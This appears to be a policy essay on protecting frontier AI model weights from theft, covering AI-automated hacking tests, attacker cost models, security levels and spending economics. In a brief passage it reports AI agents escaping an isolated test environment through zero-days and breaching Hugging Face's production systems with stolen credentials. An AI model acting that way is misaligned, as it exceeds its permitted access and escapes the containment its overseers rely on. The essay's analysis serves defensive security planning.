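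The same difference makes open release of model weights more dangerous than publishing a bomb design. Most people who could download a bomb design could not use it, because they have no enrichment plant, but far more of them could rent the computers to run a model. The bomb is therefore weak evidence that secrecy is pointless, since its spread was limited mostly by the difficulty of getting physical materials, and AI would have to rely on secrecy instead.

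For AI, chips partly take the place of uranium. A government that wants to run thousands of copies of a large model needs many chips, and export controls can make them harder to get. But a small group planning one attack may need only a few machines for a short time. Scarce chips are therefore a better barrier against a state that wants to transform its economy or army than against a terrorist. Chips may also become less scarce. Groves lost his near-monopoly of known uranium once other governments started looking, because uranium turned out to be fairly common.

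Stolen weights are also easier to trust than stolen nuclear secrets. Beria suspected that his spies' information was a trap, and Kurchatov had to hide where it came from. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) describes how Kurchatov suggested promising ideas in meetings, which other physicists then researched themselves. Secrets can also be wrong. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American idea for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviets showed it to one group of physicists but not to another, which included Andrei Sakharov. The first thermonuclear design the Soviets tested was Sakharov's, developed without the stolen information. Someone who steals a model, however, can test it by giving it tasks, and will usually find out within hours whether it is as good as expected. The developer might have hidden unwanted behaviour in it, but this is a much smaller obstacle than repeating years of physics.

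Fuchs could memorize the important ideas and write them down later, and a hacking tool is a small file, so nuclear secrets and hacking tools were harder to stop on the way out than a frontier model's weights. But dividing up knowledge protects weights less well than it protected the bomb. Seborer saw only a few parts of the design during his months at Los Alamos, while a thief who copies a complete set of weights has the whole model.

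Model weights lose their value much faster than a bomb design, so delaying their theft is more useful against a rival state. A bomb built to the 1945 design would still destroy a city today. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the spies had saved at least 18 months. If security delayed the theft of a model by that long, free models would probably have overtaken it a year before the thief got it. Delay helps less against misuse, because an old model keeps its dangerous abilities.

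A software company can also patch the flaw that a leaked hacking tool exploits, and the tool stops working on every computer that installs the patch. WannaCry's victims, for example, had a patch available for two months before the attack. No single patch can stop a model from working. Defenders can fix the flaws it finds, but anyone who has the model can use it to look for others, and some of its abilities, such as help with biology, don't depend on software flaws. People threatened by a published model might have to prepare for many different attacks without knowing which to expect.

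## How AI hacking changes the cost of theft

In the earlier examples, hacking requires skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. During 2026, AI models began doing much of this work themselves, sometimes for a few hundred dollars. If they can do the same against AI companies, defenses that work by making theft expensive may no longer keep many thieves out.

### A hardened network for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can hack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones.

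The hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI then tested three OpenAI models on it, and Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

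| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for one standard operation by a leading intelligence service, which would pay for almost 60,000 runs at $168 each.

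However, the comparison makes the models look more effective than they would be in practice. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the results do not reflect what the public versions will do, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The missing security team matters most for weight theft, because a company that notices even one noisy mistake can disconnect the intruder. In an unwatched network, an intruder can make any number of them over 15 hours.

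Results on real systems are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, about two to four times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

In July, OpenAI's models also broke into a real company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during a test that went wrong. According to The Record, they escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw), then used stolen credentials and a second zero-day to get into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack and raised the alarm five days before OpenAI confirmed that it was responsible. So AI agents can breach a company even when people are watching for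 attacks, though those people may catch them.

### Zero-days in bulk

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to a small group of large technology companies, because it was so good at finding software flaws. New Zealand's NCSC reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that the model had already found thousands of serious ones. In Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, a security executive says these included critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, some of them decades old.

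AISLE, an AI security firm, found that freely available models could detect several of the same flaws, but its researchers had first picked out the code that contained them. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding a weak point in millions of lines of code and then checking that an attack on it works. Mythos Preview did both without help. The free models could probably do more of this with well-designed tools, so AISLE's result suggests that the gap between them and Mythos Preview is real but partly due to engineering around the models.

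These discoveries weaken one of the better reasons to expect a state to hold back. In the earlier example, a state that used a rare flaw against a well-monitored developer lost future intelligence worth $81 million. But a flaw is worth no more to its owner than the cost of replacing it. If the state's own AI can find an equally good flaw for $1 million, the state has little reason to save the first one.

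### Small groups and state services

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused Anthropic's models. Anthropic concluded that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual operators. According to the report, a lone activist, several criminals and a Russian espionage group had each kept up attacks on many victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

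One of the criminals used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In one large theft of login credentials, AI agents did nearly all the work. The Russian group had agents check whether security products were detecting its malicious programs and, if so, rebuild the programs until they went undetected. This used to take human effort every time, so a new detection method made more work for the attacker. Anthropic thinks AI has now shifted that burden back onto defenders.

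Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. None of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models, so a group with Mythos may be able to do more than these cases show. But the victims were airlines, ministries and software companies, and many of the attackers got in by phishing or with credentials left exposed. The cases are good evidence that small groups can now do the work of large ones against ordinary targets, but much weaker evidence about targets that have prepared for state hackers.

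The NCSC's evidence also suggests that AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. On 24 November, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

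### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

The best public test of AI hacking against a frontier developer came in October. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral attacked Anthropic's own software for several days and failed. The agents then tried commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and broke in within 12 hours, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post report.

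Cathedral's AI agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers, and staff messages about advanced AI models, but not model weights, source code, or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic told the Post that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (statement reported in Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos*, 2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

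Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so the fact that its agents didn't reach the weights is weak evidence that they couldn't have. The days of failed attempts are more informative, because they suggest that Anthropic's own software was much harder to break than its suppliers'. The agents gave up on the strong part of the defences and went around it, which fits the earlier point about the easiest route.

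A spy could also have used this information. The messages might contain research secrets, and the records of salaries and job offers would help a spy decide which employees to try to recruit.

### What happens to the attacker's calculation

In the earlier example of hardened security, theft was worthwhile only for someone who valued the weights at more than the break-even value of 600. The next table changes the other terms one at a time and keeps the loss from exposure at 200. The numbers are invented.

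| Situation | Chance of success | Cost of the attack | Chance of exposure | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.2 | 60 | 0.3 | 600 |
| AI does most of the attacker's work | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 350 |
| It also doubles the chance of success | 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 175 |
| The defender's AI doubles the chance of exposure | 0.4 | 10 | 0.6 | 325 |
| The defender's AI also restores the old chance of success | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 650 |

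Even if AI labour made the attack free, the risk of exposure would keep the break-even value at 300, so theft still wouldn't be worthwhile for everyone. But this protection depends on investigators tracing the attack, and Anthropic warns that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an operation from how sophisticated it is. Past operations also suggest that a top state has little to lose from exposure. Cheap AI attacks therefore remove most of the little deterrence such a state faced.

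Hacking ability also makes a model's weights more valuable. A model that finds large numbers of zero-days is worth more to an intelligence service than one that only writes good reports.

AI also lets states mount more operations. In the earlier example, a service that could mount five top operations a year gave up other intelligence worth 600 to get one copy as fast as it could. If AI lets the same staff mount ten, the service can use the extra five for the theft. Those five would otherwise have gone to targets less valuable than the least valuable of its original five, which was worth 20. The service then gives up less than 200 in other intelligence to get a copy.

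AI hacking also makes more actors capable of stealing a model. In the example with 112 would-be holders, each criminal group had a 1 per cent chance of stealing the model. If AI raises that to 5 per cent, the expected number of thieves grows from 4.6 to 8.6. If each thief has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that everybody gets them rises from 21 to 35 per cent. This is probably the most serious effect of AI hacking, because security was best at keeping criminals out.

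Repeating a cheap attack does not necessarily lead to success, because attempts by one model on one network are far from independent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time against Zero Energy, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they finished, so an attacker with the older model would have gained little by trying again. The danger rises in steps as stronger models arrive, more than it rises with the number of attempts.

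### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. By November, large software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that most servers run, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credited AI for the speed.

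Every repair can also remove a flaw that an intelligence service was saving for later. Before these models, a typical exploit lasted years. Suppose that faster repairs cut the chance of an unused flaw surviving another year from 90 to 50 per cent. The stockpile would become less useful, but the state would also have less reason to save it. Even if the rare flaw in the earlier example kept its full value of $150 million, using it against the well-monitored developer would cost the state $45 million in future intelligence, down from $81 million. A theft worth $50 million would then become worthwhile, so better patching could bring some thefts forward during the transition.

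The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's agent gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit worked, but a defender's agent has no such clear sign of success. The defender's agent also works on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. When Martin reported this argument in September (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026), nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of repairs. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, which makes Chismon's warning look well founded.

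His argument applies less to the machines that hold weights than to a company's whole network. If a monitoring agent wrongly stops a large transfer from a research server, some researchers lose an afternoon of work. Losing a model would be far worse, so a developer can let the agent act before asking for approval. A false alarm does much more harm on servers that answer paying customers.

The effectiveness of limits on outgoing data also depends less on the thief's skill, and AI monitoring makes these limits more useful. In the earlier example of a 28-day transfer, a 5 per cent daily chance of discovery gave the thief a 24 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. If AI raises the daily chance of discovery to 15 per cent, the thief's chance falls to about 1 per cent.

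Physical entry and bribery have changed less, because they still need people on the spot. RUSI, a British defence research institute, expects that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will go to whoever has niche skills, insiders, or the means to combine hacking with physical operations. AI can therefore make theft much cheaper, but it can raise the cost only up to the price of bribing an insider. In the earlier example of balanced defences, digital intrusion and bribery each cost a thief 60. If the attacker's AI cuts the cost of intrusion to 10, theft costs 10. If the defender's AI raises the cost of intrusion to 200, theft still costs 60, because the thief can bribe someone instead.

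### Who gets the strongest model first

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that software makers could repair the flaws it found before attackers had anything similar. How well this works depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly the flaws are fixed. Suppose the model can find 100 flaws that matter, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance of fixing each remaining flaw every month. After one month, about 50 are left. The chance that at least one is left is still 79 per cent after six months, but falls to about 2 per cent after a year.

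One executive told Nolan that people at Anthropic expected such abilities to be widely available within 6 to 18 months. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*), but OpenAI also kept its weights closed. A second closed model shortens defenders' head start much less than an open or stolen model does. If a state copies the weights on the first day, defenders have no head start over that state.

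A thief with the weights also avoids the restrictions on customers. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block many hacking requests, and keeps Mythos 5 for invited partners. The two have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, so anyone who steals Fable 5 also has Mythos 5. AISI ran the $168 attack on Zero Energy with the safeguards on OpenAI's model turned off, so a criminal can't buy the same attack from OpenAI. He has to get around the safeguards, use a weaker open model, or find someone with the weights.

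A stolen model can help its holder steal the next one, so weight security that prevents one theft also makes later thefts less likely. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each new model with its own tools, but a 40 per cent chance if it already holds the previous model. One theft then raises the chance of the next by 30 percentage points, the chance of the one after that by 9, and so on. On average, one theft leads to 0.43 later thefts, so preventing it prevents about 1.4 thefts in total.

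A company that openly releases a model good at hacking also gives attackers a better tool for stealing every developer's closed models, including the company's own next one.

This effect is smaller if free models are nearly as good at hacking, because a stolen model then adds little to what the thief could already do. It is also limited because the developer has a newer model than the thief, and can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own network before releasing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against a network that its successors always beat, which suggests that being one generation ahead can be decisive. But the developer can't repair its suppliers' software, and a better model doesn't help much if an employee gives away a password.

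### Which security levels this evidence undermines

RAND defined its security levels by the attackers they stop, so the measures needed for each level change as attackers improve. The evidence is most worrying for SL1 and SL2. A hobbyist with a capable AI agent no longer fits RAND's definition of an amateur, and a company that met SL2 in 2024 may no longer meet it with the same measures.

The evidence against SL3 is weaker but still worrying. AISI did not grade Zero Energy on RAND's scale. Like an SL3 network, Zero Energy followed many standard good practices, but it lacked the active monitoring that a frontier developer has. Cathedral got into business systems at a company at or near SL3 but did not reach the weights, which SL3 protects with additional layers. So nobody has shown that cheap AI attacks defeat SL3. RAND's claim that SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates dates from 2024,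 however, and a developer should not rely on that claim until its own testers have attacked the network using the best current models with their safeguards off.

SL4 and SL5 are untested. No model in these trials faced hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, a network with no outside connection, or an employee it could bribe. The trials were also short. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a paper from March 2026, suggested that within "a matter of years" AI could automate hacking campaigns that last months, and a median run of 15 hours in an unmonitored network does not show that it can do so now. But in February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

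Even without a test, there is one reason to worry about the higher levels: they rely on many independent layers, so a small improvement in an attacker's chance of getting through each one compounds. For example, if AI raises that chance from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance of getting through two layers rises from 25 to 64 per cent.

| Independent layers | Chance of passing all, at 50% each | Chance of passing all, at 80% each |
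|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 64% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 41% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 17% |

Eight layers are still much better than two, but the attacker's chance of getting through all eight has grown more than fortyfold. If AI helps with only four of them, because the others depend on guards, hardware or a second person's approval, the chance is 2.6 per cent. A developer that expects AI attackers should therefore consider what kinds of layers it has as well as how many.

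## What security costs the developer, and when it is a poor purchase

Every extra layer of defence costs the developer money and slows its research, so a measure that makes theft harder can still be a bad way to spend the next million dollars.

### What each level demands

The number of independent security layers doubles at each step from SL3 to SL5. The table adds some of the less obvious requirements in RAND's benchmarks.

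| Level | Layers | Some new demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | Dedicated machines for the weights, regular sweeps of the premises for hidden devices, decoy systems that expose intruders, and checks on every supplier, down to the air conditioners |
| SL4 | 4 | Audits of the code in all hardware that staff use, specialised hardware at every outside connection, a ban on unauthorised devices, and vetting of investors |
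| SL5 | 8 | Supervision of everyone who enters, hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source, bodyguards or similar protection for key people, and no way to recover a lost encryption key |

At SL4 the developer can no longer trust ordinary hardware or software at the most critical points, and may have to rearrange its data centres. At SL5 security takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, if a serious fault stops production, engineers are still not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose it.

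RAND's experts argued most about measures like these, which interfere with people's work. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the dispute over how many people should have access to the weights. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model but don't need to read the weights file, so a restricted interface can let many people work while very few can copy the weights.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make the top security level available to American AI companies. In *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres, she explained why these companies can't simply copy secret government programmes. She said that dividing up information as strictly as those programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", that government clearances take too long, and that many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Leading engineers also don't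 want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

Security also makes computing slower or more expensive. According to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office network may be infeasible at the speeds AI data centres need. Shutting down part of a data centre to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

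Slower research matters a great deal to a company with a short lead. If new security rules slow its research by 10 per cent for a year, a company with a three-month lead loses 1.2 months, or 40 per cent, of that lead over every competitor, including those that would never have stolen anything. If the rules delay a theft by only one month, they probably weaken the company's competitive position. It may still have good reasons to adopt them, such as keeping the model from criminals.

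### What SL5 might cost

Published estimates of the cost of SL5 are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave one in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that the estimate was not well calibrated. He also thought the necessary research could take as long as five years.

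Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study of weight security, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". The proposal, written for the think tank IFP, calls for the American government to coordinate the work over two to three years. The estimate covers whole data centres, which AI companies would need in some form anyway, so the added cost of security must be lower. Nevo did not estimate that added cost separately.

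Nevo wanted the United States to have the option of moving models into such a facility, because nobody can build a secure data centre in the week after discovering that a model is dangerous. He did not propose moving every model there immediately. His plan starts with feasibility studies and small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These would be worth funding even if the country never built the full-scale version, since they would show what a full-scale facility would cost and could hold a few especially dangerous models in an emergency.

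*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same problem of long lead times. It would put the weights in enclaves, each within a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Staff would carry large transfers on encrypted physical media. The June 2026 version has 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on the facilities, hardware and workforce that a developer must plan years ahead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants are working on the project, including AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers and data centre operators.

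### Hardware that guards the weights

Many of these costs arise because ordinary servers have to read the weights, so anyone who takes control of a server can read them too. RAND recommends developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which is a chip or box that holds secret keys and uses them without revealing them. The AI version would hold the weights and return only the model's output. A hacker or bribed engineer who controlled everything around the device could still use the model, and perhaps train an imitation on its outputs, but could not copy the weights.

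Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory, is a more general form of the same idea. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed it would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, but neither was among the six most cost-effective. A library of trusted security tools and guidance came first on that list, and specifications for testing by elite hackers second. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and would benefit from this recommendation. Even so, it is plausible that companies should find out where they are weak before they pay for new chips.

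In May 2025 Thiergart said nobody knew whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives a partly encouraging answer. Its design divides the data centre into sealed parts and connects some of them by data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. According to the report, a developer could build such a centre now with proven technology. But its software would be fixed and its connections limited, so the report recommends it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. A company that updates its models constantly and serves millions of customers would find it hard to use.

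### The Gordon–Loeb model

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend to protect information. Let *v* be the chance of a successful theft without further spending and *L* the company's loss if it happens, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends *z*, the chance falls to *S*(*z*). Its net benefit is

[*v* − *S*(*z*)]*L* − *z*

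and it should choose the *z* that makes this as large as possible. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the company makes this decision once, cares only about average results, and faces a fixed loss. They also assumed that attackers don't respond to its defences, and that each extra dollar reduces the chance of theft by less than the dollar before it.

A simple case shows where their famous result comes from. Suppose that spending reduces the chance of theft exponentially, so that *S*(*z*) = *v*e^(−*kz*), where e is about 2.718 and *k* measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is then

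*z* = ln(*kvL*) / *k*

If *x* stands for *kvL*, this is ln(*x*)/*x* of the expected loss. The fraction is largest, at 1/e or about 37 per cent, when *x* = e. If *x* is 20, because security works very well, the company needs to spend only 15 per cent of the expected loss. If *x* is below 1, security works so badly that the company should spend nothing.

So 37 per cent is a ceiling, not a target. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two broad families of *S*, and in 2006 Jan Willemson found another function for which the best amount was 50 per cent. They also assumed that each dollar buys less security than the one before, which fits some measures badly. An isolated network with one forgotten connection may be barely more secure than an ordinary one, so most of the benefit can come from the last part of the spending. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, which are what people fear most from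 stolen weights.

The ceiling is still useful as a rough check. By this rule, a company should spend $10 billion on security only if it expects to lose at least $27 billion without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company certain to lose $500 million through theft should spend at most $184 million to prevent it. A company that considers only its own investment in one model will therefore not pay for SL5.

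### Why companies spend too little

A company counts its own losses, but much of the harm from theft falls on other people. If a criminal uses a stolen model to shut down a hospital, neither the patients nor the hospital can usually make the developer pay for the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government hiding a backdoor in an AI system for use in a war. The backdoor doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

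The exponential case above shows roughly how large the difference can be. Suppose a theft has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. These numbers are invented, and *k* is set so that the company's best spending equals the 37 per cent ceiling.

| Whose losses count | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft | Remaining expected loss to others |
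|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company's | $184 million | 18% | $1,655 million |
| Everyone's | $607 million | 2% | $166 million |

Spending the extra $424 million would prevent about $1.66 billion in expected losses, but the company would receive only $166 million of that benefit. Its managers could therefore decide not to spend the money even if they fully understood the danger.

A company that slows its research to protect its weights may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and Nevo calls the result a race to the bottom. Ladish thought companies' own incentives might be enough to get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

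Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, made a similar criticism when the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in December 2026. Faisal reports that she saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. According to Mehta, she said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her argument for a requirement is stronger than her criticism of the spending, because a company that describes the danger to everybody but pays only for its own share can be expected to show this mismatch, and urging it to spend more won't change that.

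A rule that covered every American developer would stop them from undercutting each other, though it would not bind foreign competitors. Governments could also pay part of the cost. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially, and Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with them.

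### What developers have promised

Developers' published security commitments mostly cover attacks by criminals and leave out those by the most capable states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security levels that Google DeepMind recommends for models with various dangerous abilities. The table compares these with Anthropic's standard and lists the attackers each level should stop.

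| Developer | Kind of model | Promised or recommended security | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its most capable models | ASL-3 | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with novel zero-day chains |
| Google DeepMind | Gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks | Level 2 | Most professional opportunists |
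| Google DeepMind | Speeds up AI research | Level 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Automates AI research | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it | Most standard operations by leading state services |

The security level Google DeepMind recommends for models that are good at hacking is strange, because the company acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, yet the level isn't designed to stop even a criminal syndicate. For models good at manipulation, the company says openly that the lower danger counts against measures with "substantial costs to innovation". That is a legitimate reason to choose weaker security, but the company is weighing its own lost innovation against harm that would mostly fall on others.

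Its condition on level 4 is easier to justify. If a competitor's equally capable model is badly guarded, a thief can steal that one instead, so one company's sacrifice may achieve little. However, if every developer waits for the others, none of them will reach level 4.

According to Nevo's proposal, OpenAI had promised no concrete security measures or benchmarks even for models that significantly increase the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public security commitments. A company may do more than it promises, but outsiders can't tell whether it does, and it can quietly stop.

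### When partial security is a poor purchase

Underspending does not mean that every additional measure is worth buying. Strengthening a route that was never the thief's cheapest, for example, wastes money.

A company can also waste money on a higher security level that stops no additional attackers. Suppose its defences already keep criminals out, and a $100 million upgrade would reduce a top state's chance of success from 90 to 85 per cent. If a theft by that state would do $1 billion of harm, the upgrade would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs, so the impossibility argument holds in this case.

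But some attackers usually fall between criminals and top states in capability. In the earlier example with 112 would-be holders, ten less capable states each had a 20 per cent chance of stealing the model. If the same upgrade cuts that chance to 5 per cent, it prevents 1.5 thefts on average. At $100 million of harm each, that is worth another $150 million, and the upgrade pays for itself. Before a company rejects a security level because it fails against the strongest attacker, it should therefore ask which other attackers that level would stop.

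Isolation and strict control over suppliers would also help protect the company from sabotage, so a calculation based only on theft undervalues them. Thiergart thinks sabotage will matter even if China catches up and has no need to steal American models. She argues that when AI does most AI research, a rival that secretly damages a model or its training data could put the developer permanently behind.

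False assurance is a more serious problem, because it can make security harmful as well as wasteful. Suppose a proposed model would bring benefits worth 300 but do harm worth 1,000 if stolen. If the chance of theft is 60 per cent, the expected harm is 600, so a responsible company doesn't build the model. The company then improves its security, estimates that the chance has fallen to 20 per cent, and builds the model because it now expects harm of only 200. This is a good decision if the estimate is correct. But if the true chance is 50 per cent, the expected harm is 500, and the company would have done better to keep its weak security and not build the model.

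Safety frameworks make this mistake easier, because they allow a developer to build or deploy a model only once it reaches a certain level of security. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that overly prescriptive rules can distract an organisation from its specific needs. A company that meets every item on a 2024 list might still be vulnerable to the AI attacks of 2026.

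The best way to avoid false confidence in security is to have capable people try to steal the weights. Ladish points out that private testers can't do everything a state can, such as planting spies or threatening people. Nevo wants the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials, and wants the flaws they find fixed quickly. Such a test costs much less than a new data centre, and it may keep a company from building a model while relying on defences that don't work.

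### Whether secure weights encourage a race

Some people worry that better security would encourage companies and governments to race towards more powerful AI. *Hot Take* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built AI with human-level abilities could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous. Each improvement in security should therefore make racing more attractive.

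Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to a government if its rival has no copy of the model, but only 20 if the rival steals one. With an 80 per cent chance of theft, winning is worth 36 on average. If security reduces that chance to 20 per cent, winning is worth 84, and the government has a reason to spend more than twice as much on it. Losing also becomes worse, because the loser can no longer expect to catch up by stealing.

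The post's author noticed that if this reasoning were right, nobody would invest much in AI while security is so weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. A likely explanation is that companies and governments are competing for different things. A spy agency that secretly copies a model doesn't take any of the developer's customers, so the developer can still earn back its investment. If so, better security makes little difference to how hard companies race. It matters more to governments, which want something their rivals lack.

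Weak security can also intensify a race, because stolen models and research secrets speed up whoever is behind. A developer that is six months ahead can spend two months on safety tests and keep its lead. If a rival steals the model after one month, those two months of testing could put the developer behind. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model probably won't be especially careful with it, and may retrain it or scale it up without the developer's precautions.

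These effects work against each other, and nobody has measured either. Much depends on how a secure leader uses its lead. Security makes the race safer if the leader uses the time for testing, but may make it worse if the larger prize leads it to go faster. The argument also does not apply to security as a defence against criminals. *Hot Take* sets misuse aside and accepts that the case for better security is much stronger for anyone who mainly worries about misuse.

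### Choosing the next measure

A developer with a limited budget should compare security measures by how much each adds to the cost of the thief's cheapest route, divided by the money and research time the measure uses up. The table uses invented numbers and assumes a thief can break in over the network, bribe an employee or go through a supplier.

| Measure | Cost to developer | Network | Bribery | Supplier | Cheapest route | Added cost per unit spent |
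|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40 | – |
| Better intrusion detection | 10 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Two-person approval | 2 | 70 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Limit on outgoing data | 5 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 4 |
| Isolated network | 40 | 300 | 60 | 200 | 60 | 0.5 |

Two-person approval is the best first purchase against this thief. Once it is in place, the thief's cheapest route is through the supplier, so a second measure against bribery would achieve nothing, and the developer should recalculate what to buy next.

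The ranking changes for a criminal group that cannot bribe anyone. Its cheapest route costs 50, and two-person approval does not change that. The limit on outgoing data raises that cost to 70, a gain of 4 per unit spent, and the isolated network raises it to 200, a gain of 3.75 per unit. A developer worried about both thieves should probably start with the data limit, which gains the most per unit spent against the criminals and nearly the most against the thief who can bribe.

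## Other conclusions drawn from the claim that weights cannot be secured

Many people who believe that China can steal American models want the opposite of open release. Some would stop companies from training a model until they can guard it, others would put AI development under government protection, and still others would have rival states deter each other with threats of sabotage.

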